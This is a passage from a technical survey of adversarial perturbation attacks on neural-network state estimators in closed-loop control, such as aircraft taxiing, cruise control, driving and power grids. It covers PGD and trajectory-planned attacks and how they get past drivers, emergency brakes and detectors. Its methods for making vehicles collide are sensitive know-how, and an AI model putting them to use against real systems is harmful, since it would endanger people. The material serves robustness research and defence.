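Large estimation errors are harmless if the command hardly changes. This can happen when the errors cancel, the steering is already at its limit, or a filter or second sensor overrides the estimate. A tester can check by measuring the largest change in the command, K(L(y + Δ)). Julian and colleagues designed their attack to maximise this change. If a study reports only errors in metres and degrees, readers can't tell whether the command changed.

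The errors must also last, or alternate in time with the vehicle's own swings.

If the deviation is provably smaller than the distance to the edge of the safe set, an attack cannot push the system out of that set, even if the network is sensitive. The taxi loop has a wide margin when it is not under attack. Katz and colleagues proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, with a heading error below 10°, settles near the centre within 16 seconds. They trained a network to imitate the camera, and the proof covers every image that network can produce.

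Lin and colleagues then allowed for worst-case errors. They recorded TaxiNet's errors on a set of test images and set limits wide enough to contain a given share of them. For an aircraft that starts on the centreline, they proved safety over 20 seconds when the limits contained 99.68% of the errors, but found that the aircraft could leave the runway when they contained 99.7%. The limits came from the network's ordinary errors, so the result doesn't show what an attacker could achieve with a given ε.

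The margin depends on the requirement, and random noise can break a 1 m requirement without threatening a 10 m one. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox that checks networks by random sampling, started the same controller 5 m off the centreline with a heading of 10° and added random noise to the pixels. After 100 m, the aircraft could not meet a requirement to be within 1 m of the centreline with 90% likelihood. With perfect estimates, it would have been within about 0.1 m.

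Pushing the aircraft off the runway takes a much larger error. By the formula for constant errors, an aircraft that starts on the centreline and parallel to it reaches the edge only if eₚ + 0.59 · e_θ is about 10 m. The disturbances that Rober and colleagues allow could contribute about 0.9 m of this, so the attacker would have to supply the other 9 m and sustain it for many seconds. Their attack did take the aircraft off the runway, so either TaxiNet was wrong by that much for much of the run, or the aircraft started in a less favourable state.

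## Attacking each measurement separately or planning over a trajectory

PGD is greedy when it runs separately on each measurement. It pushes the current estimate as far as the budget allows, without accounting for what the machine will do next. Rober and colleagues attack TaxiNet this way. In the one-number loop, no sequence of errors moves the machine further than a constant one, so an attacker can push in the same direction every time. In a loop that overshoots, however, well-timed errors of the same size can move the machine several times as far.

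### An oscillating loop

Suppose that the controller sets the machine's sideways acceleration:

acceleration = −ω² · (x + e) − 2ζω · velocity

Here x is the distance from the line, e is the error in the estimated position, and the controller receives the correct velocity. The number ω sets how fast the machine swings from side to side, and the damping ratio ζ sets how quickly the swings die out. The swings never die out if ζ = 0, and the machine does not overshoot if ζ is 1 or more.

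A constant error of −E moves the resting point from the line to x = E. If ζ is less than 1, the machine first swings past that point. A machine that starts from rest at a distance d from its resting point turns round at a distance M · d on the other side, where

M = exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)).

A machine that starts on the line therefore first reverses direction at E(1 + M), then oscillates around E until it settles there. Control engineers call this motion the step response.

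Now suppose that the attacker reverses the error each time the machine turns round. If the machine has just turned at a distance a from the line, its resting point jumps to a distance E on the other side. The machine is then a + E away from that point and will overshoot it by M(a + E), so it next turns round at a distance of

E + M(a + E) = (1 + M)E + M · a.

Each swing is larger than the last until this formula gives back the same a, which happens at

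a = E(1 + M)/(1 − M).

The table gives the distance from the line at each turning point, in multiples of E.

| Turning point | Constant error, ζ = 0.2 | Switching error, ζ = 0.2 | Switching error, ζ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 2.33 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 2.75 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 2.98 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 3.09 | 1.10 |
| Eventually | 1.00 | 3.22 | 1.10 |

When the damping ratio ζ is 0.2, an attacker who relies on the first overshoot needs a constant error of 6.6 m to reach a boundary 10 m away, while one who switches the sign of the error needs little more than 3.1 m. When ζ is 0.7, switching barely reduces the error needed.

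### The sign rule across time

No other sequence of errors within the same limit does better, for the same reason that the sign step is the best attack on a linear estimator. In a linear loop that starts at rest on the line, the deviation at time T is a weighted sum of all the earlier errors:

x_T = g₁ · e_{T−1} + g₂ · e_{T−2} + g₃ · e_{T−3} + …

The weight g_s is the deviation that a single error of size 1 causes s steps later. Each error has its own limit E, just as each pixel has its own budget ε, so the attacker maximizes the deviation by giving every error size E and the same sign as its weight. The largest deviation is E(|g₁| + |g₂| + …), where the sum in brackets is the peak gain.

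The step response gives this sum directly. For each unit of constant error, the position first rises by 1 + M, then falls by M(1 + M), then rises by M²(1 + M), and so on. Because the weights keep the same sign during each rise or fall, the sum is the total size of these movements, (1 + M)(1 + M + M² + …) = (1 + M)/(1 − M).

In *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019), Wang, Weng and Daniel used this rule to attack a simulated cart that balances a pole. A small neural network turned readings of the cart's and pole's motion into a force, and the attacker could alter only the reading of the pole's angle. To compute the weights, they replaced the network with a linear approximation and ignored the remainder, so all 2,500 errors were ready before the attack began.

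With errors of up to 0.07°, this attack tilted the pole by 0.44°, while a million steps of random errors with the same limit tilted it by at most 0.07°. Wang and colleagues explain that their attack excites the loop's resonance, which random errors seldom do. A constant error would have moved the cart to the wrong place but had little lasting effect on the tilt, because the cart can come to rest only with the pole upright. For errors below 0.014°, the tilt practically matched an upper bound they had proved, so no attack of that size could have done noticeably better.

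The taxi loop is much better damped. For small headings, Katz and colleagues' published steering gains give a damping ratio of about 0.87 and a peak gain of 1.01 for cross-track errors. Doubling the cross-track gain lowers the damping ratio to 0.61 and raises the peak gain to 1.19. By this calculation, an attacker who can cause the same error in every image has almost no reason to plan. However, a real network is easier to fool in some places than in others, and an attacker can exploit that by planning.

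### Adaptive stress testing on the taxi task

Julian and colleagues searched for sequences of image disturbances using adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to find likely ways for a system to fail. They perturbed the 128 pixels that enter the network rather than the camera image. Each pixel could change by at most δ, which corresponds to ε. The network received one image per second.

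Searching over every pixel in every image would have been infeasible, so they split the problem in two. Their verification program supplied two disturbances for each image, one for each direction of the rudder, and the reinforcement learner only had to choose between them. The size of each disturbance is therefore set greedily for each image, and only the sequence of directions is planned. Twenty images allow about a million such sequences, and a tree search can explore the promising ones.

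With δ = 0.04, pushing left at every image took the aircraft off the taxiway. With δ = 0.035 this failed, but the search found a sequence that turned the aircraft right and then sharply left, taking it off the taxiway in 21 images. The search found successful attacks down to δ = 0.028, so planning reduced the disturbance needed by between 20% and 30%.

Julian and colleagues compare the motion in a longer sequence to a pendulum that gains momentum. Resonance is probably not the main cause, because the published taxi equations give a damping ratio above 0.8 even at one image per second. The first turn more likely helps by making the aircraft cross the centreline in a gap between the dashes, where the network is easier to fool. The aircraft in the flight simulator may also have a lower damping ratio than the equations give.

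The tree search did not always find the most likely failure. It scored sequences by likelihood, treating smaller disturbances as more likely. With six options per image instead of two, it found a 46-image failure that scored worse than the 21-image sequence, which was still available. Each run took between one and six hours. A neural network that learned a policy for any starting position took 24 to 36 hours.

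### Gradients through the simulated loop

PGD can also plan a whole trajectory at once if the attacker has a simulation with known slopes. Let F stand for one full turn of the loop, through the camera, the network, the controller and the physics:

xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, Δₜ)

The attacker wants to maximise a cost C(x_T), such as the squared distance from the centreline at the end. One iteration starts with an ordinary simulation from time 0 to T. The attacker then works backwards from p_T = ∇C(x_T) with

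pₜ = Aₜᵀ pₜ₊₁,

where Aₜ holds the slopes of the next state with respect to the present state. The vector pₜ gives the change in the final cost per unit change in the state at time t. If Bₜ holds the slopes of the next state with respect to the perturbation, the gradient for the perturbation at time t is

Bₜᵀ pₜ₊₁.

One forward and backward pass gives a gradient for every pixel of every image. For a 30-second taxi run with ten images a second, that is 38,400 values. The attacker takes one PGD step on all the pixels and simulates the run again.

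Havens, Keivan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, use the same recursion to find the worst starting state, without perturbing the sensors. This lets them estimate how far from equilibrium a system can start and still return. Their objective is the squared norm of the final state, so the recursion begins with p_T = 2x_T, and p₀ is the gradient with respect to the starting state.

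The recursion needs the slopes of the camera image with respect to the state, and nobody has a formula for those. Havens and colleagues avoid the problem by nudging each number in the starting state by a small amount h and simulating the run again. With L_T for the cost as a function of the starting state ξ, and eⱼ for a vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, the estimated slope is

(L_T(ξ + h · eⱼ) − L_T(ξ)) / h.

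For a pendulum, whose state is two numbers, computing a gradient takes three simulated runs. The controller in their experiment reads two colour images of 84 × 84 pixels, which together contain 42,336 numbers, so computing the gradient for perturbing just one such input would take 42,337 runs. Havens and colleagues therefore say the method is no use for finding the worst attack on images. An attacker could instead train a network to imitate the camera, as Katz and colleagues did for the runway, and pass gradients through that network. The planned attack would then exploit errors in the imitation as well as in the estimator.

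Long simulations can also make the gradient vanish or explode, because p₀ contains the product of the slopes at every step. In the stable one-number loop with kT = 0.1, each step multiplies the gradient by 0.9, so about 0.003% of it remains after 100 steps. If deviations grow by 5% per step instead, the gradient is two million times larger after 300 steps, and a tiny model error can reverse its sign. Havens and colleagues warn against long simulations because the gradient can vanish.

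The gradient shrinks partly because early errors in a stable loop have little effect by the end. The attacker can then plan over a shorter period. In the oscillating loop with ζ = 0.2, the last five swings account for 96% of the possible deviation.

Like any PGD search, this one can get stuck in a local optimum. On a simulated cart-pole, some of the starting states that Havens and colleagues estimated to be safe were unsafe. They suggest that PGD may have missed the worst starting state, or that the simulated runs may have been too short to show the failure.

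### Looking ahead without a full plan

An attacker can sometimes avoid a long calculation at each step. In the oscillating loop, the error that produces the 3.2E swings always pushes the machine in the direction it is already moving, so an attacker who can see the motion can follow this rule without predicting anything. The attack is still greedy, but its immediate aim is to add energy to the swing rather than to make the estimate as wrong as possible in one fixed direction.

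Dynamic programming extends this idea to other systems. Let V(x) be the most damage that an attacker can do from state x onwards, let c(x) be the damage at the present step, and let γ be a number slightly below 1 that discounts later damage. Then

V(x) = max over allowed Δ of [c(x) + γ · V(F(x, Δ))].

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) proves that, under mild conditions, a fixed control policy has a best attack that is deterministic and satisfies an equation of this form. An attacker who knows V can run PGD separately on each measurement to maximize V at the next state. If each search finds the maximum, this works as well as planning further ahead.

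An attack that does well at each step can miss the best overall attack if it doesn't account for the value function V. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) proves this for a common method that minimizes the policy's probability of choosing its best action. The paper gives a small decision problem where another attack lowers the total reward further.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured the difference on four simulated walking robots. Its attack used a second neural network, trained by reinforcement learning to choose perturbations that lowered the robot's total reward. This attack needed no gradients from the robot's network. The table compares it with a per-step attack that changes the command as much as possible and one that uses a learned estimate of long-run reward. All attacks on a given robot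 had the same l-infinity budget, and lower rewards mean more damage.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Largest change in command | Estimate of long-run reward | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 | 2101 | 1410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4472 | 3007 | 2869 | 1336 | 1086 |
| Ant | 5687 | 5261 | 1759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 | 5486 | 1836 | 489 | −660 |

Most of the improvement over the first per-step attack comes from using long-run reward. The trained attacker does more damage on Ant and HalfCheetah, where it makes the robots move backwards. The comparison somewhat favours the last two columns, because Zhang and colleagues tried several settings for those attacks and reported the most damaging. The robots also had end-to-end policies that read joint positions and speeds, so these gaps may differ in size for an image-based estimator.

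An attack can be effective while looking only one step ahead. Fan and colleagues pass gradients through a learned model that predicts the next observation, then through a score for how unsafe that observation looks. In 7 of their 15 combinations of task and budget, this attack did more harm than reference attacks with access to the victim's own estimates of long-run reward and safety cost. A good prediction of the next step may be more useful to an attacker than a poor long-run estimate.

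### The least noise that causes a failure

When a network chooses from a short list of commands, a tree search can find the smallest sensor noise that leads to a failure from a given start. Each branch of the tree is a command, and a verification program finds the least noise that would make the network choose it. The search ranks each path by the largest noise it requires at any step, and always extends the path with the lowest value. When it reaches an unsafe state, it has already ruled out every path that requires less noise. Unlike PGD, it therefore guarantees that no smaller noise can cause a failure within the permitted number of steps.

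For a network that advises drones on avoiding other aircraft, the least noise that led to a collision was 0.63% of each reading's range. The least noise that caused a failure was 1.6% from one starting state of a cart-pole and 7.1% in a formation-flying task. On the cart-pole, an attacker trained like the one in the table first succeeded at 1.65%. Two per-step gradient attacks, which use timing rules to disturb as few steps as possible, needed 13.2% and 14.7%. None of the failures in these tasks came from noise at a single step.

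The method does not suit a steering angle that can take any value. The formation-flying network chose from 16 combinations of rudder and throttle, so each step multiplies the number of paths by up to 16. When the researchers replayed the noise they had found against a version with continuous controls, the aircraft came closer together but never collided.

### Planning for an unknown future

An attack planned over a trajectory depends on measurements that do not exist yet. *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Ma, Sharp and colleagues, 2020) handles this with model predictive control, which replans at every step. In the paper's simulation, a car uses a Kalman filter to track the car ahead, and the attacker alters the camera's distance and speed readings but not the radar's. At each 0.05 s step, the attacker predicts the coming readings with a motion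 model, plans all the remaining changes and applies only the first.

In one test, the attacker had to suppress ten consecutive collision warnings. When the attack began at the first warning, it failed at one step because the filter also used earlier readings, which kept its estimate from changing fast enough. When the attack began 1.25 seconds earlier, it suppressed all ten. A greedy attacker who always made the largest change also suppressed all ten with the same head start, so planning did not make the attack more successful in this test. Planning did make it harder to notice. The greedy attack gave the wrong warning light at 23 of the 25 steps before the target period, while the planned attack changed the light at none of them, and the sum of its squared changes was about 30 times smaller.

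Replanning also lets the attacker respond to chance events. In a simulated system with one state and random disturbances, *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) found that an attack that used information as it arrived did more harm than one fixed in advance. Some studies remove this uncertainty by giving the attacker the whole trajectory beforehand. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic for robots in use and treats the result as an upper bound.

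An attacker with an inaccurate model can lose much of the benefit of planning. Suppose the attacker switches the sign of the error on a fixed schedule in the oscillating loop with ζ = 0.2. If the attacker underestimates the time between turning points by 20%, the swings settle at 1.8E instead of 3.2E. If the attacker overestimates it by 20%, they settle at 2.7E. An attacker who watches the machine and switches the sign when it reverses direction does not need to know the timing in advance.

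The greedy PGD attack in *Spoofing the Latent State* perturbs each image separately, using only the weights of the image encoder and without access to the parts of the system that predict and plan. It took about half a second per image on one graphics processor, which is too slow for a loop that processes ten images a second. A greedy attack would find nearly the largest possible deviation if the loop is well damped and the network is about equally sensitive everywhere. In other loops, a better-timed sequence within the same budget might succeed even if the greedy attack fails.

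## Closed-loop experiments and the safeguards around them

Rober and colleagues used PGD to attack two simulated control loops, one for an aircraft that taxis using a camera and one for a vehicle that estimates its position from its distances to landmarks. Although the attacks were greedy, they drove both systems out of their safe sets.

### The taxi attack

The aircraft followed the taxi equations, with small disturbances to its position and heading. A flight simulator supplied the images for the small TaxiNet. A PGD attack with ε = 0.021 sent the aircraft off the runway. With the GUARDIAN safety filter, which corrects the steering when the true position might be unsafe, the aircraft stayed on the runway under the same attack and from the same start.

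This run shows that an attack of this size can defeat the loop, but not how often it would. Even if the researchers had picked the starting state at random, one failure in one run would fit any failure rate from a few per cent to 100%. The paper's text does not give the starting state or the false position the attack aimed for.

The starting state matters because it may help explain why this result differs from an earlier one. When Julian and colleagues pushed left at every image, changes of up to 0.035 per pixel were not enough, but PGD succeeded with a limit 40% lower. PGD is unlikely to have found better perturbations than their verification program, so the difference probably comes from the set-up. For example, the aircraft may have started closer to the edge, and the network received ten images a second instead of one.

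Rober and colleagues also do not report a run from the same starting state without an attack. They rely on proofs by Katz and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues that the loop is normally safe, but those proofs do not cover all starting states, only most of them. They also do not compare PGD with random noise of the same size. Random noise would probably have failed, since it failed for Julian and colleagues with a larger perturbation budget, although Julian and colleagues tested different starting states.

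### The landmark attack

The vehicle in the landmark simulation moves in a plane, and its state is its position and velocity. The network estimates this state from the last three sets of distances to four fixed landmarks. The controller accelerates the vehicle along a roughly circular path inside a 10 m square, which is the safe set. The attack changes each distance by up to 5 cm to pull the estimate towards the centre of the circle, so the true position drifts towards the edge of the square.

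Unlike the taxiing aircraft, these vehicles had a standard safety filter even before the researchers added GUARDIAN. This filter overrides the controller when the estimated state comes too close to danger, but it used the same false estimate as the controller, so it could not react to the vehicle's true position. Rober and colleagues ran twenty trajectories for each of two landmark layouts, and the standard filter did not keep them all inside the square. They do not say how many left it, and they did not test random errors of 5 cm.

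### Why the triangular layout was more vulnerable

The landmarks formed a square in one layout and a triangle in the other. The attack caused larger errors with the triangle, especially at the top left and bottom right of the path. Most of the landmarks in the triangle lie along the diagonal between those two corners, and position estimates from landmarks in a line are much more accurate in one direction than in the other.

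If a vehicle moves 1 cm straight away from a landmark, the distance grows by 1 cm. If it moves 1 cm sideways, the distance hardly changes. Suppose, for illustration, that the line from the vehicle to each landmark makes an angle β with the diagonal, with two lines tilted to one side and two to the other. When the vehicle moves a small distance d across the diagonal, each reading changes by only d · sin β. An attacker who can change every reading by ε can therefore imitate a vehicle that has moved across the diagonal by

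ε / sin β.

The corresponding limit along the diagonal is ε / cos β. The altered readings fit the false position exactly, so no estimator that uses only these four distances can detect the alteration.

Rober and colleagues describe the effect with a matrix modelled on the Fisher information matrix, a standard measure in statistics of how precisely data determine an unknown quantity. Let H be the table of slopes that gives the change in each distance per unit change in each coordinate of the position. The matrix is

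(1/ε²) · HᵀH.

Its larger eigenvalue, λ₁, measures how much information the readings contain about the best-measured direction, and its smaller one, λ₂, does the same for the worst-measured direction. The condition number is their ratio, κ = λ₁/λ₂. It equals 1 when the readings measure all directions equally well. In the illustration,

κ = cos²β / sin²β,

so the largest shift across the diagonal is √κ times the largest shift along it. The table gives the limits for ε = 5 cm.

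| Angle β | Condition number κ | Largest shift along the diagonal | Largest shift across it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 1 | 7.1 cm | 7.1 cm |
| 20° | 7.5 | 5.3 cm | 14.6 cm |
| 10° | 32 | 5.1 cm | 28.8 cm |
| 5° | 131 | 5.0 cm | 57.4 cm |

The first row is for a vehicle at the centre of the square layout. Near the diagonal of the triangular layout, the angles are smaller and the same 5 cm budget has a much larger effect.

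In the simulations, the errors were largest where the condition number was high. That number depends only on where the vehicle and the landmarks are, so training a better network would not remove the weakness. Rober and colleagues also calculated how far any perturbation within the budget could move the network's estimate at each position. These limits were wide in much the same places, which suggests that the geometry, rather than the particular network, causes most of the difference.

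A larger error is not always more dangerous, however. When a vehicle is on the diagonal, the landmarks measure its position well in the direction towards the centre, so the extra error probably lies mostly along the circle. That would put the vehicle ahead of or behind its planned position, not outside the path. The paper reports the size of the errors but does not separate them by direction.

### Failures without an attacker

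The taxi loop can also fail without an attack. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* searched for every starting state from which the aircraft would leave the runway, using a version of TaxiNet that reads larger, colour images. The researchers took 101 values each for the cross-track position, the heading and the position along a 150 m stretch of runway. They rendered an image for each of the roughly one million combinations, recorded the resulting steering, and then worked backwards from the runway's edges.

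When the calculation was repeated with perfect estimates, some starts were still unsafe because the aircraft could not turn in time. Many more were unsafe with the network's estimates, and these additional failures are the ones that better perception could prevent.

One cause was the side marking, which the network mistook for the centreline. To confirm this, the researchers took a night image in which the marking was barely visible and gradually blended in the marking from a morning image. The error in the cross-track estimate grew as the marking became brighter. Further along the runway, though, darkness kept the network from making out the centreline. An aircraft that started near the left edge ran off the runway at night, although it taxied safely from the same start in the morning.

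*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) extended the comparison to evenings and overcast mornings. Overcast weather dimmed the marking, and the aircraft completed its run. In the evening, the aircraft's own shadow was visible but made little difference. Fremont and colleagues, however, had found that the shadow caused failures. Starting too close to the edge led to failure in all conditions.

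These failures make it harder to interpret a single attacked run. A random search needed 145 simulations on average to find one failure due to the marking, so a small test without an attack could easily miss it. The network's existing errors can also help an attacker, because where it already puts the aircraft 3 m too far to one side, an attack in the same direction needs to add 3 m less error. A study of attacks on TaxiNet should therefore run each starting condition with and without the attack and count the failures that occur only with it.

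### Cruise control with a driver and emergency brakes

A car with a learned estimator normally also has a driver and an emergency braking system. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025, first posted in 2023) examined how much these safeguards help. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a safe distance from the car in front. They attacked OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software with more than 10,000 active users, which uses a neural network to estimate the distance and relative speed of the car in front from camera images.

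In the simulations, the car began 75 m behind a slower car and approached it at 60 mph. Zhou and colleagues compared three ways of perturbing the part of the image that showed the car in front. The first made random changes, the second used Auto-PGD to make the car in front seem further away, and the third, a control-aware attack, accounted for how the cruise control would respond and what the safeguards would detect. All three attacks began only in situations where unwanted acceleration would be dangerous. The researchers ran each attack 1,000 times without safeguards, then repeated the tests with them.

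The safeguards included a simulated driver, who braked 2.5 s after a warning or anything unusual, and limits on acceleration and braking commands. The automatic emergency brakes were switched off, connected to the attacked camera, or connected to a separate camera. The table shows how often each attack caused a collision.

| Attack | No safeguards | Safeguards on, emergency brakes off or on the attacked camera | Safeguards on, emergency brakes with their own camera |
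|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Auto-PGD | 53.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Control-aware | 100% | 82.6% | 48.7% |

Timing mattered as much as the perturbation. Without safeguards, only 3.5% of runs ended in a collision when the researchers started the control-aware perturbations at random moments.

The safeguards stopped all 534 Auto-PGD attacks that had caused collisions without them, but this does not show that they would stop PGD in general. Zhou and colleagues report that the simulated driver noticed Auto-PGD's perturbations and intervened in every run. By default, the driver noticed a perturbation when it changed the pixels by more than 15% on average. The control-aware attack never changed a pixel by more than 1.5%, so the two attacks had different budgets. Auto-PGD could also take only five iterations per image, because a new image arrived every 0.05 s. A fairer comparison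 would limit both attacks to 1.5%.

The 82.6% figure also depends on how observant the driver is. It stayed the same as long as the driver missed average changes of up to 1.5%. When the driver could notice a change of 1%, the success rate fell to 20.4%, and at 0.5% it fell to zero. Real drivers are probably closer to the inattentive end, since the control-aware perturbations were almost imperceptible to the 30 people surveyed, and few drivers watch the camera display as closely as the simulated one did.

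### Safeguards that share a false estimate

The control-aware attack succeeded partly by feeding false distances to the emergency brakes as well as the cruise control. To test this, Zhou and colleagues recorded the acceleration and braking commands that the attack had caused and replayed them with unaltered images. The car received the same dangerous commands, but the emergency brakes now had correct distances, and the collision rate fell from 82.6% to 34.5%. The standard filter in the landmark simulation had the same weakness.

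An independent sensor only partly solves the problem. When the emergency brakes had their own camera, they came on in every run, but too late in 48.7% of runs because the attack changed the car's speed gradually. Combining the camera with radar in a Kalman filter did not prevent collisions either, because the filter blends the two measurements and a false camera distance still affects the result.

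The researchers also tried to clean the images by compressing them, reducing the number of colours, smoothing them or adding noise. Some settings weakened the attack but also caused dangerous driving when there was no attack. The attack always succeeded at the settings that kept normal driving safe.

Zhou and colleagues then tested a real 2020 Lexus running OpenPilot. With the car parked at various distances from another, the attack raised the distance estimate by an average of 16.2 m. For a moving test, they built a car-sized model out of plastic pipe, with a photograph of a car on the back, and pulled it along with two small robots. The Lexus approached at 28 mph from 50 m away. Without the attack, it slowed down and followed the model safely, but with the attack, it hit the model. The emergency system gave its warning 1.5 to 2.2 s before the impact, less than the 2.5 s an average driver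 needs to react. The paper does not give a success rate for this test, so it does not show how reliably the attack works on a real car. The researchers reported the problem to Comma.ai, the company behind OpenPilot.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, studied the safeguards in more detail on a newer version of OpenPilot. They added errors directly to the network's output rather than computing perturbations, and took the sizes of the errors from earlier attacks. In some runs, the car in front appeared 10 to 38 m too far away. In others, a false road curvature made the car steer out of its lane, and the rest had both errors. Without safeguards, every run ended in an accident. The table shows the share of these accidents that each set of safeguards prevented.

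| Safeguards | False distance | False curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Emergency brakes alone, with false data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Emergency brakes alone, with independent data | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver and command limits | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Driver, command limits and independent emergency brakes | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

Independent data made a large difference when the distance was false, the situation emergency brakes are designed for, but almost none when the curvature was false. The brakes prevented some accidents with false curvature only because the car was also closing in on the one ahead, so they stopped it before it left the lane.

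Independent emergency brakes prevented every accident caused by a false distance in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but only about half of the collisions in the earlier study. The earlier study used faster cars (60 mph instead of 50) and a gradual attack, while Chen and colleagues added fixed errors. A safeguard that handles a sudden, large error may therefore do worse against one designed to grow slowly.

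Adding safeguards sometimes made the car less safe. When both estimates were false, the driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents, but the driver, command limits and independent brakes together prevented only 51.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to emergency braking, which had priority over the driver and so blocked the steering that would have kept the car in its lane. Their figures only partly support this explanation, because the driver and command limits without emergency brakes prevented just 38.3%. The command limits therefore seem to have done more harm than the brakes.

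The driver's reaction time mattered most for steering errors. A driver who reacted within 1 s prevented 77.5% of the accidents caused by false curvature, compared with 40% for one who took 3.5 s.

OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without any false data, ten of them when the car in front suddenly braked to a stop. As with TaxiNet, some of the accidents in the attacked runs might have happened anyway.

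### Anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector flags measurements or behaviour that do not fit normal operation. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, proved that under certain conditions an attacker can drive a system into an unsafe region with little chance that any detector will flag the attack.

Detectors may still catch less careful attacks. *AD²* (2026) tested attacks on the cameras of simulated self-driving cars and proposed a detector fast enough to run while the car is driving. The attackers did not know the networks' weights, and the networks turned images into driving decisions without a separate state estimate. According to the paper, researchers have barely studied how such systems behave under attack in a closed loop.

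### Other recent tests

Sharing sensor data between cars creates another way to falsify an estimate. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), two simulated cars exchanged what their sensors detected, and one misreported its own position by up to 0.5 m. The other car combined the data and so misjudged where nearby vehicles were. The simulation ran the whole chain from the sensors to the brakes 20 times a second.

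The attack made the car brake needlessly on 9 of 12 roads where it otherwise drove normally. In another test, the attack made a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the lane appear to be outside it. The car braked late in 4 of 10 runs, and the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 s to less than 1.5 s. In the worst run, the car was still moving at 22 km/h when it was about 60 cm from the vehicle, with 0.1 s left before a collision. These samples are small, but the needless braking is easier to interpret than the result of the taxi attack because it can be compared with normal driving on the same roads.

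*ReasonBreak* (2026) shows why that comparison is necessary. It attacked driving models that combine images with reasoning in words. Successful attacks led to about three or four more collisions, depending on which part of the model's output they targeted. Some attacked runs had fewer incidents of one kind than normal runs, because a car already driving badly could be pushed away from one accident and into another. One of the models, Alpamayo1.5, often left the road even without an attack, so counting only its accidents under attack would have been misleading.

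Tests on real vehicles often leave out the last part of the loop for safety. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD on an Audi Q8 as it drove through three junctions in Germany. The car's ordinary software produced 97 numbers describing its own motion, the lane and the ten nearest road users. The attack changed these numbers before a neural network used them to predict the car's path over the next 20 time steps.

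PGD took ten steps of α = 0.01, enough to use its full budget of ε = 0.05. Without an attack, the predicted final position was less than 0.08 m from the true one. A single step of size ε raised this error by 1.8 to 2.9 m. PGD often raised it by more than 5 m, and at most by nearly 8 m. The network never controlled the car, so the test does not show whether the car would have left its lane or whether its next measurements would have corrected the error.

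The budget in this test is hard to interpret because the same ε applies to distances, angles and speeds. The attack could also change entries that are meant to be exactly 0 or 1, such as whether a road user is present. Normal software would never produce 0.95 there, and a simple check could reject it. Some of the 8 m error may therefore come from inputs that a real system could rule out.

Outside transport, *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) applied PGD to the voltage measurements in a simulated power grid. The target was a learned controller that reads the voltages directly, without a separate estimator. The researchers attacked it in about half of the later training runs so that it would learn to keep the voltage stable despite false readings.

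## Training estimators to resist the attack

The engineers who train an estimator have its weights, its gradients and a large set of images, which is all they need to run PGD. In adversarial training, they attack their own network throughout training and correct its weights after each attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained classifiers this way with one-step perturbations in 2014, and Mądry and colleagues did so with PGD in 2017.

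### One training step

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights W to make the average squared error small over N images yⱼ with known states xⱼ. Adversarial training makes the average small after the worst allowed change to each image:

minimise over W: (1/N) · Σⱼ max over ‖Δⱼ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖L(yⱼ + Δⱼ) − xⱼ‖²

The two problems are nested. PGD handles the inner maximum, one image at a time, and ordinary gradient descent then changes the weights.

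Take the 128-pixel linear estimator again, with an estimate for one training image that is 0.10 m too far to the right. PGD's perturbation, Δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ), raises the error e to 0.234 m. The trainer now holds this perturbation fixed and moves each weight against the slope of e². With η for the learning rate, the update is

wᵢ ← wᵢ − 2ηe · yᵢ − 2ηe · Δᵢ.

The middle term is the ordinary training correction, but with a larger e. The last term moves every weight towards zero by 2ηeε, because Δᵢ has the same sign as wᵢ. If the clean estimate had been too far to the left, both e and Δᵢ would change sign and the weights would still shrink. Each step therefore makes the estimator slightly less sensitive to its pixels.

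Training against a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, because each PGD iteration takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step.

### When the inner attack is weak

Training can lower the inner maximum found by the search either by shrinking the network's worst error or by changing the network so that the search no longer finds that error. The training loss falls in both cases. The second outcome is more likely when the search is weak, with too few steps or steps that are too small, and a test that uses the same weak search will not reveal it.

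*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* shows this on a simulated power grid with 123 connection points. A learned controller set switches, batteries and solar inverters once an hour to keep every voltage within 5% of its nominal value. The researchers trained one controller normally, one against a one-step attack and one against PGD. The attacks changed each voltage reading by up to 0.1 to push the controller towards the command it rated worst. PGD took 20 steps of 0.0125 from a random start, enough to cross the full range of allowed changes. The table gives the number of voltage violations over 50 simulated days. Rewards closer to zero are better.

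| Training | Reward without attack | Violations under one-step attack | Violations under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −7.11 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
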